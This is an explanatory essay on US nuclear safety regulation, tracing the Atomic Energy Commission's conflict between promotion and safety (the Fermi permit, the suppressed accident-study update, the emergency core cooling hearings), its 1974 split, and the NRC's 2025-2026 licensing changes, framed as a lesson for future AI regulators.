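# Nuclear safety regulation under promotional and strategic pressure, from the Atomic Energy Commission to the 2025 executive orders, and what it predicts for AI regulators

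## What a nuclear safety regulator does and who presses on it

A nuclear safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a company may build and run a reactor, writes the safety rules the company must follow, and inspects the plant for as long as it operates. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), opened in January 1975. It is led by up to five commissioners and oversees 94 commercial power reactors, which supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. Japan's counterpart, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), dates from September 2012. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog in Vienna, writes safety standards for states to apply but does not license reactors.

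Most governments with a nuclear regulator also want electricity, exports, prestige or, in some states, weapons from nuclear technology. The Trump administration, for example, aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The regulator is therefore part of a government with a stake in its decisions, and since the 1950s legislators have tried several ways to keep that stake from influencing safety judgements. Governments that set up bodies to oversee artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, since many want both safe systems and a lead over other countries.

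### How the United States licenses a reactor

Nearly all the American plants now running needed two approvals, a construction permit and later an operating licence. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence. In March 2026 the NRC issued a further set of rules, Part 53, for new kinds of reactor unlike the large water-cooled plants its older rules were written for (Marshall and Camacho, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, 2026).

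The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the steps as they stood before the 2026 changes. A company first submits a safety analysis report and an assessment of the environmental impact. The safety report contains the design, data on the site, and an analysis of hypothetical accidents and the features meant to prevent or limit them. NRC staff check whether the application has enough information to review and, if it does, enter it on the docket.

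Staff then check the application against the regulations. They look at earthquakes, floods and population around the site, the design and its predicted behaviour in an accident, the plant's radioactive discharges, the emergency plans, and the company's competence to run a reactor. They write up the result in a safety evaluation report. This review is usually the longest part of the process.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of up to 15 outside experts, reviews the staff's draft. According to Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve's *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (2026), staff mostly check whether a design complies with the rules, while the committee considers the plant as a whole and asks what could go badly wrong. It reports publicly and directly to the commissioners. If it recommends a change, staff must either make it or explain in writing why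 they will not, and the commissioners settle any disagreement. The committee has no veto, but applicants have often done what it asked. In 1959 it would not accept a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to build one. The same paper, co-written by former NRC chair Meserve, estimates that ACRS reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of total licensing time before recent efforts to speed them up. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), an NRC rule published on 17 November limits the committee to reviews that the NRC thinks the statute requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first.

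The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to hold a public hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. Congress added this requirement in 1957, the same year it gave the ACRS a statutory role, because it distrusted the licensing decisions of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. For decades the hearing came at the end of the process, and the commissioners or a licensing board used it to check whether the staff's review was good enough. The Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) changed that. Staff now run the hearing themselves, about 30 days after docketing, and take up to three hours of public comments. The NRC argues that the worry behind the 1957 law ended when Congress abolished the AEC, that a further check on the staff is unnecessary,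 and that the old format gave the public no chance to speak. These are fair points, and an early hearing may well draw more useful comments. But when nobody contests an application, only the ACRS now routinely examines the staff's safety findings from outside, and the NRC also cut back the ACRS in 2026.

People with an interest in a plant can still ask for a separate, contested hearing on a particular safety, security or environmental issue. New deadlines apply to contested proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

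The NRC's commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, have final authority over a licence. A combined licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, with criteria for passing each one, and the company may not start operating the plant until the NRC has verified the results. The NRC then continues to inspect the plant for the rest of its life.

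### What "adequate protection" asks for

The basic standard is in section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC to make sure that a plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define that phrase. The American Nuclear Society has published principles that the former NRC commissioner William Ostendorff drew from the statute and the case law. Under these principles, the NRC has wide discretion in applying the standard, may apply it case by case, must confine itself to radiological hazards, and need not demand zero risk. In 1956, the chairman of the ACRS told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

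The law limits how the NRC may consider costs in that judgement. In the 1980s the NRC adopted a rule on backfitting, which means ordering changes to a plant that already has its licence, that let it weigh costs in all such decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, sued, and a federal appeals court threw the rule out in 1987. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the NRC may not count costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but it may count them when it considers safety measures beyond that level.

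The cost of a safety measure therefore matters only once a plant meets a minimum level of safety. Suppose staff want an operating plant to install a second backup power supply. If they judge that the plant falls below the minimum without one, the owner has to pay for it regardless of cost. If they judge that the plant is already adequate, they have to show that the second supply would bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense. The statute doesn't set the minimum as a number. Someone who wants cheaper regulation can therefore seek it without changing the law, by influencing the people who make the judgement or the time and information they have to make it.

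### Why the regulator depends on the applicant

Most of what the NRC knows about a new reactor comes from the company that wants to build it. When the NRC certifies a standard design for use at many sites, it says it bases the safety review "primarily on the information submitted by the applicant". This is partly a matter of principle, since the company that stands to profit carries the burden of showing that its plant is safe. It is also practical, because the company drew the design, ran the tests and holds the results, and a regulator would need something close to a second design team to produce all this itself.

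Staff can demand more data, make their own calculations and refuse an application that contains too little evidence, but they cannot easily notice a test the company never ran. That takes experience with similar plants, which is scarce when the technology is new. The AEC had this trouble in the 1950s. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) reports that nobody then had firm answers on how radiation altered reactor materials or how steel held up under stress. Walker, who was the NRC's historian when he wrote it, adds that the AEC would grant a construction permit before it had final technical data and leave the remaining safety questions for later. Today's regulator has decades of records on water-cooled reactors, but Bowen and colleagues point out that many of the designs now heading for a licence do not operate anywhere. On those designs, applicants again know much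 more than the regulator.

### Pressure, capture and independence

Promotional pressure on a safety regulator comes from people in government or industry who want the technology built and used. Strategic pressure relies on arguments about national security, energy security or rivalry with other states. The same official can apply both, as AEC commissioner Thomas Murray did in 1953 when he argued for civilian power plants by warning of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Strategic pressure is harder for a regulator to answer. The regulator can examine a utility's claim that a delay is costing it money, but it has no way to check a claim that the delay will help a rival state, and the evidence for that claim may be secret.

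A double mandate is a legal duty on one body both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety. The term describes the body's duties, not how well it carries them out. The AEC had a double mandate from 1954, alongside its work on nuclear weapons. Congress ended the arrangement with the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The Act gave regulation to the NRC and development to a second new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

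Regulatory capture is a state in which a regulator regularly serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Two well-known accounts differ on when it begins. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which public anger produces a vigorous commission, the public loses interest, and the commission, left alone with the firms, comes to see their welfare as its business. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that firms generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, because the state can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. On his account, a regulator may serve the industry from the day it opens.

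Neither account fits nuclear power very well. In Walker's history, American utilities held back in the mid-1950s because of the costs and hazards, while Congress and the AEC pressed for speed. A regulator that gives way to a president or a minister has not been captured in Stigler's sense, though the effect on safety may be just as bad. A run of quick approvals does not prove capture either, since the applications may have been good. Proving capture requires a pattern of decisions that favour the industry and an independent standard of what the public interest called for.

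A regulator's formal independence is the freedom from direction that the law gives it, while its actual independence is how freely it decides in practice. The NRC's independence is in dispute. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, found that President Trump's 2025 nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency, partly because the NRC must now submit changes to its regulations to the White House. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this: "We make and we own our regulatory decisions." He also said that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do. Nieh knows the agency better than the think tank does, but he also has more reason to defend it. The two sides seem to be talking about different decisions.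 The think tank's example concerns control of the rules, and Nieh's assurance is most convincing for individual licences. A regulator could keep control of all its licensing decisions and still lose control of the standards it applies.

### The international rule on separation

States have agreed that nuclear regulation should be separate from promotion. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they drew up after the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, came into force in October 1996 and had 80 parties by March 2017. Article 8(2) obliges each party to take steps to secure "an effective separation" between the regulator's work and that of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) also requires that the regulator have adequate authority, competence, money and staff.

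The IAEA's safety standards also call for an independent regulator, though they do not in themselves bind states. Its *Fundamental Safety Principles*, as quoted in the IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, call for a legal framework "including an independent regulatory body". Its *General Safety Requirements Part 1* goes further than the Convention by requiring the regulator to be effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose interests could unduly influence them.

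The Convention binds its parties only loosely. It requires them to separate regulation from promotion, but a government can claim to have done that while keeping both under one minister. Japan was already a party when it placed its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* (2017), a guide to how the treaty works, it covers land-based civil power plants, which leaves out military reactors, where strategic pressure is likely to be strongest. Compliance rests on peer review, with no penalty for a poor result. Every three years, each state submits a national report, other states send questions, and delegates debate the answers in confidence. The IAEA advises that the regulator itself prepare the report, with the involvement of the plant operators, so a regulator that lacks independence would write the first official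 account of that problem.

### Six routes of pressure and a timeline

Pressure reaches the safety decision by six main routes:

- Double mandate: officials who must promote a technology also judge whether it is safe, so the conflict sits inside their own job.
- Dependence on the operator: the company supplies the facts, and with them much of the framing of what counts as a safety problem.
- Budgets: whoever controls the money decides how many reviewers there are and how experienced they can be. The White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time NRC employees, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.
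- Control over appointments: a president or minister who picks the regulator's leaders, and can perhaps dismiss them, need not dictate any particular decision.
- Fixed deadlines: a time limit caps the number of questions that staff can pursue. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 set such limits for the NRC, though Nieh told Murphy that his staff would take longer where safety required it.
- Authorisation by another department: the DOE or the military can approve some reactors itself. Under a rule of October 2026 commercial applicants can then reuse the results before the NRC, which insists that it will still review each design independently.

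The main dates are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act creates the AEC and gives the government a near-monopoly of the technology. |
| 1954 | A new Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear power to private companies and tells the AEC both to encourage and to regulate it. |
| 1974 | Congress breaks up the AEC. The NRC begins work on 19 January 1975. |
| 1979 | Part of a reactor core melts at Three Mile Island. |
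| 2001 | Japan sets up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). |
| 2011 | An earthquake and tsunami lead to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. |
| 2012 | The NRA replaces NISA. |
| 2024 | The ADVANCE Act directs the NRC to license reactors more quickly and efficiently. |
| 2025 | President Trump signs four orders on nuclear power, among them Executive Order 14300. |
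| 2026 | The NRC issues Part 53, moves the mandatory hearing, sets deadlines for contested hearings and narrows ACRS reviews. Nieh expects the overhaul of its rules to run well into 2027. |

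## One agency for promotion and safety: the Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The AEC began as a weapons agency. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 its main tasks were to produce uranium and plutonium for bombs and to develop and build the bombs. The government kept ownership of these materials and the plants that made or used them. Congress also encouraged the AEC to explore peaceful uses, but the agency put off any large civilian effort until the weapons programme was secure. Five commissioners, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed, set policy, and a general manager ran daily operations. Contractors did most of the work. In 1952 they employed some 135,000 people, while the AEC employed about 6,700 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The contractors' staff included the scientists at the national laboratories, who would later test reactor safety equipment for the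 agency.

The Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, though not the fuel, and gave the AEC a double mandate. The agency had to run a programme "to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful nuclear energy, and it had to license the reactors in a way that would protect public health and safety. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's official history of early nuclear regulation, recounts that Congress repeated the phrase about health and safety throughout the licensing sections but hardly discussed what the dangers were. Congress left the standards to the AEC. President Eisenhower had asked for flexible licensing rules because he wanted to encourage private industry as much as possible.

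The AEC therefore had to regulate an industry that it was still trying to create. In 1955 it began helping companies build demonstration reactors. The same year it set up a Division of Civilian Application under Harold Price, which handled licensing and also encouraged industry. The division could not do its own research, so it relied for technical evidence on the applicants, the ACRS, and the AEC's Division of Reactor Development, whose job was to get reactors built.

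### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress supervised the AEC through a single committee with unusual powers, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber in the same party. Both chambers sent it every bill on atomic energy and usually passed what it recommended. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee enforced this strictly.

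The committee often criticised the AEC, but in the mid-1950s its main complaint was that the agency was moving too slowly. In 1956 its Democratic majority backed the Gore-Holifield bill, which would have ordered the AEC to build six prototype power reactors itself. Senator Albert Gore called the development of nuclear power a race in which "anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". The Senate passed the bill by 49 votes to 40. In late July the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191.

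Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, opposed the bill because he thought private companies could build the reactors. That gave him a reason to want private projects to show quick progress. The AEC's overseers disagreed with him about who should do the building, but both wanted reactors soon, and neither had much to gain from a long safety review.

### The Fermi reactor permit

The most advanced of the private projects was a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes new fuel from ordinary uranium while it runs. The Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Walker Cisler of the Detroit Edison utility, wanted to build it at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water, would cool the reactor. The company later named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

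Nobody had run a breeder of that size. The AEC had a very small one in Idaho, and on 29 November 1955 part of its core melted in an experiment. The scientists had known this could happen and had planned to shut the reactor down quickly, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slow control rods. The event took about two seconds. Later analysis attributed it to fuel rods that bowed in the heat and sped up the reaction.

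Cisler's company applied for a construction permit in January 1956. The ACRS met on 3 June, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its opinion to the AEC's general manager three days later. He wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee doubted that the necessary experiments could be finished before the planned start of operation. It also wanted the AEC to speed up work on a larger experimental breeder, which could serve as a prototype.

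The committee's members differed over how likely further tests were to settle these questions. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineer who led its subcommittee on fast reactors, said he was about 95 percent confident and some colleagues were as low as 50 percent. He later wrote that his one serious argument against a licence was the lack of a prototype. He said new technologies always produced surprises, many of them from "matters of apparently trivial detail".

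On 28 June, before the AEC had decided on the permit, Strauss told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to attend the ceremony. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee, mainly to support the AEC's request for research money. He was also worried about safety, and he told Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, about the ACRS letter.

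Anderson demanded a copy. The commissioners replied that advisers needed privacy to give frank advice, and offered him the letter if the Joint Committee would keep it confidential. Anderson sent it back. When the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, asked for a copy, the AEC refused, although Price had given one to the company in mid-June. The company had almost four months to prepare answers to the advisers' objections before the AEC published the letter in October, after trade unions had challenged the permit. The AEC admitted to the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

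The commissioners voted on 1 August. Price told them that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them. His staff thought that tests by the company and the AEC would solve the problems before the reactor ran, and proposed a permit on that condition. Commissioner Harold Vance said that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit in such a case, but that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Murray, who voted against, asked that the press release mention the split, and his colleagues declined.

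The AEC had a reasonable case for issuing the permit, which allowed the company to build the reactor but not to operate it. McCullough told his committee that the outcome was "temporarily a happy solution", because the AEC had tied the project to the research that the committee wanted. The Supreme Court accepted this two-step approach in 1961, when it upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company has spent millions on a plant, the momentum is on its side, and "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'". Any regulator would face this pressure, but it would be stronger for one that had recruited the company.

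The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the plant released little radioactivity. Brooks had correctly expected a small detail to cause trouble, and the AEC could fairly say that the plant's defences had contained the accident.

### Separate staff under the same commissioners

The dispute led Anderson to propose dividing the AEC into separate agencies for promotion and regulation. Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, studied the idea and advised against it. They accepted that having one division do both jobs exposed the AEC to criticism, "whether justified or not", but favoured changes within the agency. They thought good engineers would not want to work for a body that only regulated, and that if a new agency recruited badly, safety reviews would get worse and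 the industry would suffer too. They also thought regulators needed daily contact with the people who designed and tested reactors, and the AEC held most of the country's expertise.

This remains the best argument for a double mandate. It was strongest in the 1950s, when very few people understood reactors, and it weakened as universities and companies trained more people who did. It also depends on regulators learning what the developers know, which did not happen in the later dispute over emergency cooling.

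Congress chose partial measures in 1957, including the public hearings and the statutory role for the ACRS described earlier. It also required the committee's reports on reactor applications to be public. The AEC's commissioners had already started holding separate meetings on regulatory business. In 1961 they created a Director of Regulation, who reported directly to them instead of through the general manager. In 1963 the regulatory staff moved to separate offices.

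These changes separated the people who reviewed applications from the people who promoted reactors, but the same five commissioners still directed both groups, and the money for safety research stayed on the development side.

### The accident study and its unpublished update

Companies would not build reactors without insurance, and private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. In 1956 the Joint Committee therefore considered a bill to limit the industry's liability and have the government pay part of the damages. The bill stalled that year amid the fight over Gore-Holifield, but it became law in 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act. To help Congress judge the risk, the AEC asked its Brookhaven laboratory to estimate the harm a severe reactor accident might cause.

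The AEC published the result in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. The Brookhaven team considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for perhaps 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a large city. They estimated that the worst case, in which half the core's radioactive material escaped into the air, would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They could not calculate how likely this was, because no large reactor had run for long. The experts they asked gave odds of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year for a major release.

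The AEC did not hide these alarming figures, and publishing them served its purposes. They showed Congress why the industry needed protection from liability.

By 1964 the Price-Anderson Act was coming up for renewal and utilities were ordering much larger reactors, so the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the 1957 study. Officials hoped that improved safety features would make the results more reassuring, but the new estimates were worse. A reactor several times as powerful holds several times as much radioactive material, and the team again assumed that the containment building would fail. The most cited figures from the drafts are up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, with contamination over an area as large as Pennsylvania. The AEC did not publish a report. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that the consequences could be greater than in the 1957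 study and that such accidents were very unlikely, but gave no figures. Congress extended the Act that year. The AEC released the drafts only in 1973, under pressure from a Freedom of Information Act request.

Readers can learn little about risk from a death toll without a probability, and the AEC's engineers had no sound way to estimate one. But the 1957 study had the same problem, and the AEC published its numbers with a frank account of the uncertainty. The main change between the two studies was that utilities were now ordering reactors, and the new numbers could hurt sales.

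Because the AEC kept the update private, outsiders also had only old figures. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scaled up the 1957 study to fit modern reactors and concluded that in bad weather the lethal effects might reach 75 miles downwind. An AEC laboratory had done the same calculation six years earlier.

### Emergency core cooling

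By then the worst accident had become a practical question for licensing because of doubts about one piece of equipment. A large reactor of the early 1970s held about 100 tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes. At full power the centre of the fuel reached about 4,000°F, while water flowing past kept the tubes, or cladding, at about 600°F. If a large pipe broke, the water would escape and the chain reaction, which depends on it, would stop. But radioactive material in the fuel would still produce enough heat to melt the fuel.

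The emergency core cooling system is meant to pump in fresh water and cover the fuel again within a minute or so. If it failed, the core could melt through the steel vessel within an hour and through the containment's concrete floor within about a day.

Designers relied on simplified computer programs to predict how the system would behave. In November and December 1970, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho checked these programs against a small model. Steam rushing out of the broken pipe carried the emergency water with it, so the water did not cool the model core. The tests showed that the programs had made a wrong prediction, although the model was far too crude to prove that a real system would fail. The safety case for every large reactor depended on programs of the same kind.

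The tests came late because Milton Shaw controlled the research. His Division of Reactor Development and Technology both developed new reactors and studied the safety of existing ones, and his main interest was the breeder reactor. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the ACRS had asked for realistic tests for years. Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that between 1965 and 1968 about $12 million, or 8.5 percent of what Congress had voted for reactor safety research, was spent on other things or not spent at all.

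The AEC responded quickly to the Idaho tests. A task force proposed rules in mid-June 1971, and the commissioners adopted them on 29 June as "Interim Acceptance Criteria". The main rule limited the hottest cladding to 2,300°F in an accident. Every reactor that was running or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. Delay would have cost the utilities millions of dollars a month.

Some of the AEC's own experts had objected beforehand. On 1 June Morris Rosen, head of the branch that reviewed these systems' performance, and his deputy Robert Colmar told the task force that the programs could not predict a system's performance with enough assurance to support licensing. That month the AEC stopped funding experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new limit. Swollen rods can block the passages that emergency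 water has to flow through. William Cottrell, who directed safety research at Oak Ridge, protested in writing that "no one really knows what will happen" in a core after such an accident.

Opponents of individual plants took up the issue. In December 1971 the board hearing the Indian Point 2 case, about a reactor north of New York City, told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the interim criteria. To avoid repeating the argument at every plant, the AEC held national hearings, which ran with long breaks from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973. The AEC appointed the board for these hearings, kept the final decision for its commissioners, refused to let its opponents subpoena witnesses or documents, and would not send anyone from the ACRS. It did release many internal memoranda after the opponents threatened to sue.

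The testimony of the AEC's staff and contractors was damaging:

- Rosen said that the AEC was disregarding the advice of a significant portion, more likely a majority, of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff. Colmar called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason".
- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, said that he could not personally support all of its testimony. A 20 percent change in one variable, which was within the error of measurement, might mean that systems the AEC had accepted would not prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, thought the criteria cautious enough but agreed that Lauben understood that point better than he did.
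- Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge read out the names of 28 colleagues who, he said, shared his reservations.
- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for the contractor, said that Shaw's office had inhibited free and open discussion in his laboratory's reports, to avoid having to answer inquiries from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", and said that reports should be factual and avoid speculation.

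Rosen had been moved from his post to an advisory job just before the hearings began, and Haire lost his post after testifying. Their superiors denied any reprisal. Even if that is true, other staff could have concluded that dissent might harm their careers. An AEC lawyer accidentally handed over papers that included a list of tips for witnesses, one of which was never to disagree with established policy.

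But the AEC's leaders did not all agree. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told Oak Ridge's director that his scientists should give their views in full. Most readers know the transcript through excerpts chosen by the critics, which probably overstate how united the staff were. Hanauer and Shaw still defended the criteria at the end, and all but one of the reactor manufacturers thought them too strict.

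In autumn 1972, with the hearings still under way, the AEC told its local boards to set the cooling issue aside and go ahead with licensing 17 new plants. The final criteria, which the commissioners announced on 28 December 1973, lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, capped oxidation of the cladding at 17 percent of its thickness, and required more cautious assumptions in several calculations. The AEC's staff thought some reactors might have to cut their output by as much as 20 percent until their owners upgraded the equipment. Henry Kendall, the physicist who had led the Union's technical case, called the changes largely cosmetic, because nobody had yet shown by experiment that the systems would work.

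The hearings produced tighter rules than the industry wanted, but the plants those rules would govern were already built or under construction. A regulator that found a basic fault would have had to shut down plants in which utilities had invested billions of dollars. Larger experiments with a small working reactor in Idaho began only in 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The AEC's engineers were therefore probably right that the emergency cooling systems would cope, but they did not have the evidence to know it when they licensed the plants.

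### The Calvert Cliffs judgment

The AEC also lost a case about its environmental duties in the summer it issued the interim criteria. Since January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) had required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC took almost a year to write rules for doing so. Under these rules, a licensing board did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them at the hearing, and some hearings could not consider them at all until March 1971. The AEC would also accept other agencies' approval on matters such as water quality without making its own assessment.

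Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland sued, and on 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's "crabbed interpretation of NEPA makes a mockery of the Act". He thought the AEC had treated the law as a nuisance instead of carrying it out. He wrote that the agency could not "simply sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to raise problems. He also rejected its appeal to the country's need for electricity, writing that fear of a power crisis must not create "a blackout of environmental consideration".

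The judgment concerned the environment, not reactor accidents, and other agencies were also slow to apply NEPA, so on its own it does not prove that the AEC's promotional duty caused the delay. But the AEC justified the delay by citing the need for an orderly transition and more power plants, which were the utilities' concerns. Schlesinger, who took over as chairman a few weeks later, did not appeal. In October he told an industry audience that the AEC existed to serve the public interest and that the industry would have to solve its own problems.

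### How far safety suffered

A good deal of evidence supports the AEC's defenders. Mazuzan and Walker describe an agency that tried to secure adequate protection without rules so strict or rigid that the industry could not grow. They wrote the history as employees of the NRC, which may have made them more sympathetic to its predecessor, but they had full access to the records, and they criticize the AEC over the Fermi letter. In their account, the engineers on every side of that dispute took safety seriously and believed that nuclear power had no future unless reactors were safe. A promoter has this reason to be careful, because one disaster could finish the industry.

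The technical uncertainty was also real. In 1956 nobody could have proved the Fermi reactor safe or unsafe, and in 1971 nobody could have settled the cooling question without years of tests. An independent regulator would have had the same gaps in its knowledge, and Congress would still have pressed for more reactors, so it might have granted many of the same licences.

No accident at an American power reactor in these years is known to have harmed the public. This good record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the country's power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total by 1974, and most of the largest were new. Even if each plant's yearly chance of a serious accident had been one in 1,000, far higher than the AEC believed, the country would probably have had none by then.

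The cases do document damage to knowledge about safety. The AEC's promotional side could influence reviews without ordering anyone to pass a bad design, because it could decide which experiments to fund, which findings to publish and when the commissioners had to vote. The reviewers had to work with the information that resulted. Putting them in a separate office did not fix this, because they had never controlled the research. Their independence helped less when the people who controlled the money for tests preferred to spend it on the next reactor.

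The AEC accepted part of this criticism before it closed. In May 1973, Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who had succeeded Schlesinger that year, moved safety research on conventional reactors from Shaw's division to Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the ACRS. Shaw resigned within weeks. The agency's researchers in Idaho were reportedly "dancing in the streets". Promotion and safety remained under the same commissioners, but later in 1973 the AEC asked for the legal separation that Congress enacted in 1974.

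## The 1974 split and what it left in place

The AEC's request for a legal separation suited the White House, which had its own reasons for breaking up the agency. In 1971 President Nixon had proposed a Department of Natural Resources to bring together the government's scattered energy programmes. It would have set policy and budgets for the AEC's research but otherwise left the AEC as it was. In June 1973 he proposed a separate Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), built around the AEC's laboratories and staff. Because the developers would move to ERDA, the regulators needed an agency of their own.

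The energy crisis made the plan urgent. Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States in October 1973. On 7 November Nixon called for national self-sufficiency in energy and asked Congress to create ERDA during its current session. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate's version of the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), ERDA's main task was to develop technologies that would make self-sufficiency possible by as early as 1984. Administration officials urged Congress to hurry so that a five-year, $10 billion research programme could start.

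Safety was a real motive for the split, but the government's own account put it second. On 10 October 1974, the day before President Ford signed the bill, the budget director, Roy Ash, sent him a memorandum, now in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), that listed three purposes: combining energy research in one agency, separating nuclear promotion from safety, and setting up a council to coordinate energy policy. Ash called the separation "a reform long sought by many groups" and explained that moving the AEC's research into ERDA would achieve it in the process.

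The bill's supporters wanted different things from it. The AEC's critics wanted a regulator with no stake in selling reactors. Walker reports that Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably speed up the process. The bill's House sponsor, Chet Holifield, had tried in 1956 to make the AEC build six power reactors. They could all support separation without agreeing on whether an independent regulator would license more reactors or fewer.

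The administration's bill would have changed little for the regulators. It renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept the regulatory staff's organisation intact, and let the sitting AEC commissioners stay on without a new Senate vote. The regulators would have relied on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research, much as before. The Senate committee rewrote these parts to require Senate confirmation of every commissioner, replace the single Director of Regulation with three directors who could each go straight to the commissioners, and give the new agency its own research office. It also added penalties for companies that failed to report dangerous defects. The final Act kept the three offices.

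### What each agency received

| | ERDA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Nuclear weapons, reactor development, uranium enrichment, and research on coal, solar and other energy | Licensing, inspection and safety research for civilian nuclear power |
| Leadership | One administrator | Five commissioners |
| Offices | Six programme areas, from nuclear and fossil energy to conservation and defence | Nuclear Reactor Regulation; Nuclear Materials Safety and Safeguards; Nuclear Regulatory Research |
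| Budget, fiscal 1975 | $4,193 million | About $140 million |
| Staff | 7,124 | About 1,900 |

ERDA had about 30 times as much money as the NRC, but that overstates the gap because ERDA also made the country's nuclear weapons and worked on other kinds of energy. Still, the administration planned to spend $473 million on the breeder reactor alone in fiscal 1975, more than three times the NRC's whole budget.

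The regulators were still better off than before. The AEC's spending on regulation had risen from $9 million in 1969 to $54 million in 1974, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations called its regulatory division "weak and undernourished" beside the development side. About $53 million for safety research made up much of the increase in 1975. For the first time, the people who judged reactors could also decide which experiments to pay for. However, the AEC office that supervised safety research had only 54 staff, and contractors carried out the experiments, mostly in AEC laboratories that now went to ERDA, so the NRC depended on the developer's laboratories for most of its research.

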